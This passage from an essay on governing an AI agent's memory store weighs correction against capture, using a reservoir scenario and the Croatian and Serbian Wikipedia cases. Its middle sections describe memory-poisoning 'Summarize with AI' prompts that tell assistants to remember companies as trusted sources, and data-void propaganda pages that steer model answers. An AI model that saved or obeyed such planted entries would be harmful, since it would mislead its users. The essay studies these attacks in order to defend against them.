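Kharazian and colleagues compared the Croatian edition with the Serbian one, which had a similar history and faced similar pressure but seemed largely to have escaped capture. The Serbian edition's founders gave administrator powers to almost anyone who stayed for a month, so the administrators had varied political views. Its written rules limited voting in administrator elections to people whose accounts had been active for at least three months. A local charity also brought outside scrutiny.

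That comparison has since become less clear. On 30 March 2026 the Foundation banned at least six very active editors of the Serbian edition, some of them administrators, from all its projects. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) report in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* that the Foundation gave no public explanation, as is usual for its bans. Serbian magazines had criticised the edition in 2024 and 2025 for nationalist and pro-government bias. But an experienced editor told the newsletter that the six included both supporters and opponents of the government and did not seem to have worked together. Three other administrators gave up their powers, and Serbian editors published an open letter to the Foundation.

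The Foundation may have stopped a second capture, or it may have removed the wrong people. Without knowing its reasons, an outsider can't tell which, or rule out that the Foundation itself has taken a side.

### Companies that write themselves into an assistant's memory

The curators in the Croatian case were insiders, but an outsider can also gain influence by getting a user to submit an entry unknowingly. Over 60 days, researchers at Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to get users to submit such entries for advertising.

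The companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page or in an email. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and then remember the company as a trusted source or cite it in future conversations. Some prompts also included a full paragraph of marketing copy. All 31 companies were real businesses, including one that sells security products. Free software lets any website add such a button.

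The company proposes the entry, the user's click submits it, and the assistant decides whether to save it. The user can delete it but has no reason to look for it. The entry is easy to remove once someone notices it.

Microsoft found the prompts by searching links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", which would miss prompts worded more carefully. It reported that success varied between assistants and over time, but not how many prompts produced a saved entry or changed a recommendation. In laboratory tests of poisoning, models often saved a planted fact without using it later, so the 50 attempts may have had much less effect than one would expect from their number.

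An entry about whom to trust can do more harm than a single false fact. Microsoft notes that an assistant that trusts a website may also trust comments strangers leave there. If the reservoir agent stored "the contractor's website is authoritative", it would treat every page it later read on the site as authoritative, including pages written after the entry was stored.

### Websites written for AI to find

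A party with no access to the store can still fill the places where the agent looks for information. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has used AI tools to publish millions of items. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) concludes that the network's purpose is almost certainly to shape language models' answers.

Studies disagree about whether this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of questions, and that it had grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In the paper's own audit of 416 answers from four chatbots to 13 questions, only 5% supported a false claim. Another measure, citation of a Pravda site, came to 8%, nearly always in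 reply to a question about an obscure detail that reputable outlets hadn't covered.

The largest study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), also found low rates. It collected nearly 90,000 responses from five models to 6,000 questions. Fewer than 10% of responses to questions about Kremlin narratives agreed with those narratives, and the share was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

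Other tests produced higher figures. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises an analysis by the think tank Demos of 3,000 answers about claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% rebutted them. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%.

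GDI's figures include answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. Multiplying these shares by the repetition rates gives about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's. Both are still far above Greene and Shapiro's figure, probably in large part because of the choice of topics. Models resist a planted claim fairly well when better sources exist, but not when the planted page is almost the only source.

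Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They chose 56 topics with little reliable coverage, published one page of their own on each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Their pages appeared in 31% of answers, and in 42% when the page was on an established website or one they had submitted to search engines. Only about 27% of the answers that used or cited a planted page included a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly.

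The average rate for well-covered news is therefore a poor guide to the reservoir. Almost nobody publishes anything about intake B, so a contractor with one web page could supply most of what the agent finds.

DFRLab argues that an operator can deal with such sites by blocking them during a search. GDI's small test supports only part of this. Blocking 191 sites removed them almost entirely from Claude's search results, reducing the number of affected answers from 30 of 34 to 1. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim did not clearly differ, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. The claims may have reached Claude through other sites. A blocklist also lets its owner exclude legitimate sources, so a manager who wanted to silence residents could add their websites to it.

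Blocking can't remove what a model learned in training. Many developers train models on Common Crawl, a public archive where DFRLab found 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A model doesn't necessarily absorb the pages in the archive. A large open model from Meta could complete a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, but DFRLab couldn't get it to reproduce text from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages there. A town that is about to freeze a model should first test it on claims from sources like these, because afterwards the town can only add entries that contradict them.

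### Dividing the keys

One obvious safeguard is to require several people to approve a change. Suppose five board members each hold a signing key, and software accepts a new rule for the store only with three signatures. If each member has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

or a little under 1%. The numbers 10 and 5 count the ways to choose three or four members from five. A single official with sole control would be corrupt 10% of the time.

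Requiring more signatures makes it harder to force a bad change through, but easier to block a good one.

| Signatures required | Corrupt members needed to force a bad change | Chance | Corrupt members needed to block a good change | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.86% | 3 | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 0.05% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |

Requiring a board to be unanimous therefore protects it well against capture but leaves it badly exposed to entrenchment. The town could require four signatures to widen the agent's powers and only three to restrict them.

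The calculation also assumes that the members are independent. If one official appoints three of the five, the chance of a bad change under the three-signature rule rises to about 10%, which is the chance that the official is corrupt. The Croatian edition's separate roles came under one group's control in roughly this way. Different bodies, such as the health authority, the residents and the town council, should each appoint members, and none should appoint more than two.

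Even an honest, independent board might have approved everything the manager did between years 2 and 7. Each proposal was reasonable, and the board would have seen them months or years apart. To catch the pattern, the board would need a yearly report on how the agent's decisions on a fixed set of test cases have changed.

### Comparing stores, watching from outside and hearing appeals

A town can also compare its store with one it doesn't control. If the health authority kept its own samples of the reservoir, it would have samples from the winter storms that the manager stopped sampling. An auditor could ask the agent the same hundred questions with each store and investigate where the answers differ. Similarly, the Jasenovac article looked wrong when compared with four other editions.

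But a difference between two stores doesn't show which one is wrong. Kharazian and colleagues cite research that found five different accounts of the 1995 Srebrenica massacre in five Wikipedia editions. Two stores can also agree because they copied the same source. A store that takes its samples from the waterworks would have the same gap in winter.

Outside witnesses would not have stopped any of these captures, because they don't read the log's entries. Wikipedia's edit history was public throughout the Croatian capture. An outside monitor has to read the entries and have its own access to the evidence. The checkuser who fabricated data was able to because most editors had no right to see the data.

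A resident who reports brown water should be able to appeal to someone whom the manager neither appoints nor pays, and the manager shouldn't be able to lower the report in the rankings while the appeal is pending. On Croatian Wikipedia, critics had to appeal to the people they were criticising, who could block them. The global process was independent, but for years it lacked an effective way to act on complaints. People who appeal also need to know the reasons for the decision. The banned Serbian editors and their supporters can't show that the Foundation's reasons were mistaken without knowing what those reasons were.

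### Asking fresh copies of the agent

Frozen weights make another safeguard possible. Forethought suggests that, for an important decision, the town could start many fresh copies instead of one and give each a summary with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies would then compare their views, and some could advise on how to brief the others. Forethought expects this to remove much of the arbitrariness, though perhaps not all. A majority vote could also cancel out random drift.

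In the slow capture, however, all the copies would read that the intake was clear after 27 of 30 storms. They would agree whatever the order, and their agreement would make the mistake look thoroughly checked. Asking them how to brief the others wouldn't help, because none of them would know about the archive. The summaries need different authors as well as a different order. One could come from the waterworks, another from the health authority, and a third from a resident who opposes early reopening. If the copies' decisions vary with the author, the auditor knows to compare what each author left out.

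Copies also disagree by chance, so the town needs to know how often they disagree when given the same input. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* measured this by giving identical questions to several copies of each chatbot. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash differed on whether to support a false claim in 17% of cases on average, compared with 3–4% for the other three chatbots. GDI asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken a certain Ukrainian village. The answers ranged from finding no evidence of it to stating it as fact. Some of this variation may have come from the web search, which the town could hold constant. If 3 of 20 copies dissent when they all have the same summary, 3 dissenters after the order changes are not evidence that the order matters.

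### Five tests for telling correction from capture

Since each safeguard can fail, the town needs a way to judge a change after it has happened. Five questions cover most of what separates correction from capture:

1. **Authority.** Did the rules entitle these people to make this change, and could they have rewritten those rules by themselves?
2. **Disclosure.** Did they publish the change, their reasons and the effect they expected?
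3. **Truth.** Would the agent still hold the resulting beliefs if it read everything relevant that the town knows?
4. **Reversibility.** Can the town restore the earlier state, including whatever the change left out?
5. **Contest.** Can someone who objects get a decision from an independent party with the power to act?

| Test | The manager's changes | Croatian administrators | Companies' planted entries | Foundation's 2026 bans |
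|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes, for each step | In form, but they rigged elections | No, the user wanted only a summary | Yes, under its own policy |
| Disclosure | Each step, but not the combined effect | No, they decided in private | No | The bans, but not the reasons |
| Truth | No, although every entry is true | No | Doubtful, since nobody checks the claim | Unknown |
| Reversibility | Partly, but nobody can now sample the missed winters | Mostly, over several years | Yes, if the user looks | Probably |
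| Contest | No, complaints rank too low | No, for most of the decade | Only by deleting the entry | Weak without reasons |

The truth test is the most useful against a careful curator because it applies to the overall picture the entries create, not just to each entry. It also takes the most work, since someone has to gather the information the agent didn't see.

A failed test is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove capture. An engineer who closes a dangerous intake at night can't consult the public first. The Foundation may have kept quiet to protect people, and contributors to the newsletter's report asked for anonymity because they feared for their safety. In such cases the town could require an explanation by a fixed date. In the Croatian case, the public assessment came about seven months after the leader's ban.

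### When the owner openly changes the agent's purpose

The tests are harder to apply when the owner hides nothing. Suppose that in year 20 a drought has made water scarce. The founders told the agent to keep the water safe and froze it so that no later council could weaken that goal to save money or win votes. They provided no way to amend it. The present council, which owns the reservoir, votes 7 to 4 to add an entry stating that water counts as safe if it meets the legal limits and that the agent should stop applying its wider margins. The council signs the entry, publishes it with an honest estimate of the extra illness it expects, and promises to review it every year. Residents can challenge it in court.

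The change passes the tests of disclosure and contest, and it passes the test of truth because the entry accurately reports the council's decision. The council can delete the entry later, although it can't undo any illness that results. The dispute is therefore about authority, specifically whether owning the reservoir includes the right to change the agent's purpose.

The council can argue that the people who drink the water today should decide how much risk to accept. They elected the council and can remove it, but they can't vote out the founders. The founders didn't foresee the drought, and they were an earlier council with no better claim to rule than this one. Forethought warns that very stable institutions could be dangerous if they carry out badly chosen and inflexible values. It also says that possibly almost nobody would build such an institution around a goal they couldn't later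 change. If so, the founders might also have wanted to be able to change the agent's goal. Since the council could lawfully switch the agent off and buy another, preventing the council from adding one entry seems to protect very little.

The founders can reply that they froze the agent for this situation. A promise that lasts only until it becomes expensive gives no protection, and dialysis patients may have moved to the town because they relied on it. Voting openly and publishing the decision doesn't give a majority the right to put a minority at risk. Forethought also says that some kinds of stability may be crucial for humane values and liberal democracy to survive. The founders could add that the council changed the agent's behavior without changing its instructions. Those instructions still read "keep the water safe", and the entry works only because language models tend to follow what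 they retrieve. A resident who read the instructions would be misled about what the agent now does.

The founding document should settle the matter if it says who may change the purpose and how. If it requires a vote of all residents, seven councillors can't replace that vote with an entry in the store, however openly they act. If it says nothing, the council has the better claim to decide what happens to the reservoir, but the founders are right about the method. The council should retire the agent and commission one with the new goal in its instructions. This costs more and requires new safety tests, but both are appropriate because the council expects the change to make people ill.

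A drought may not leave time for that. In that case, the council could add a temporary entry. Software outside the model would delete it after 90 days unless the residents voted to keep it while the town prepared a replacement. Before voting, the residents would need to get the archived samples and the health authority's estimate from someone other than the manager.
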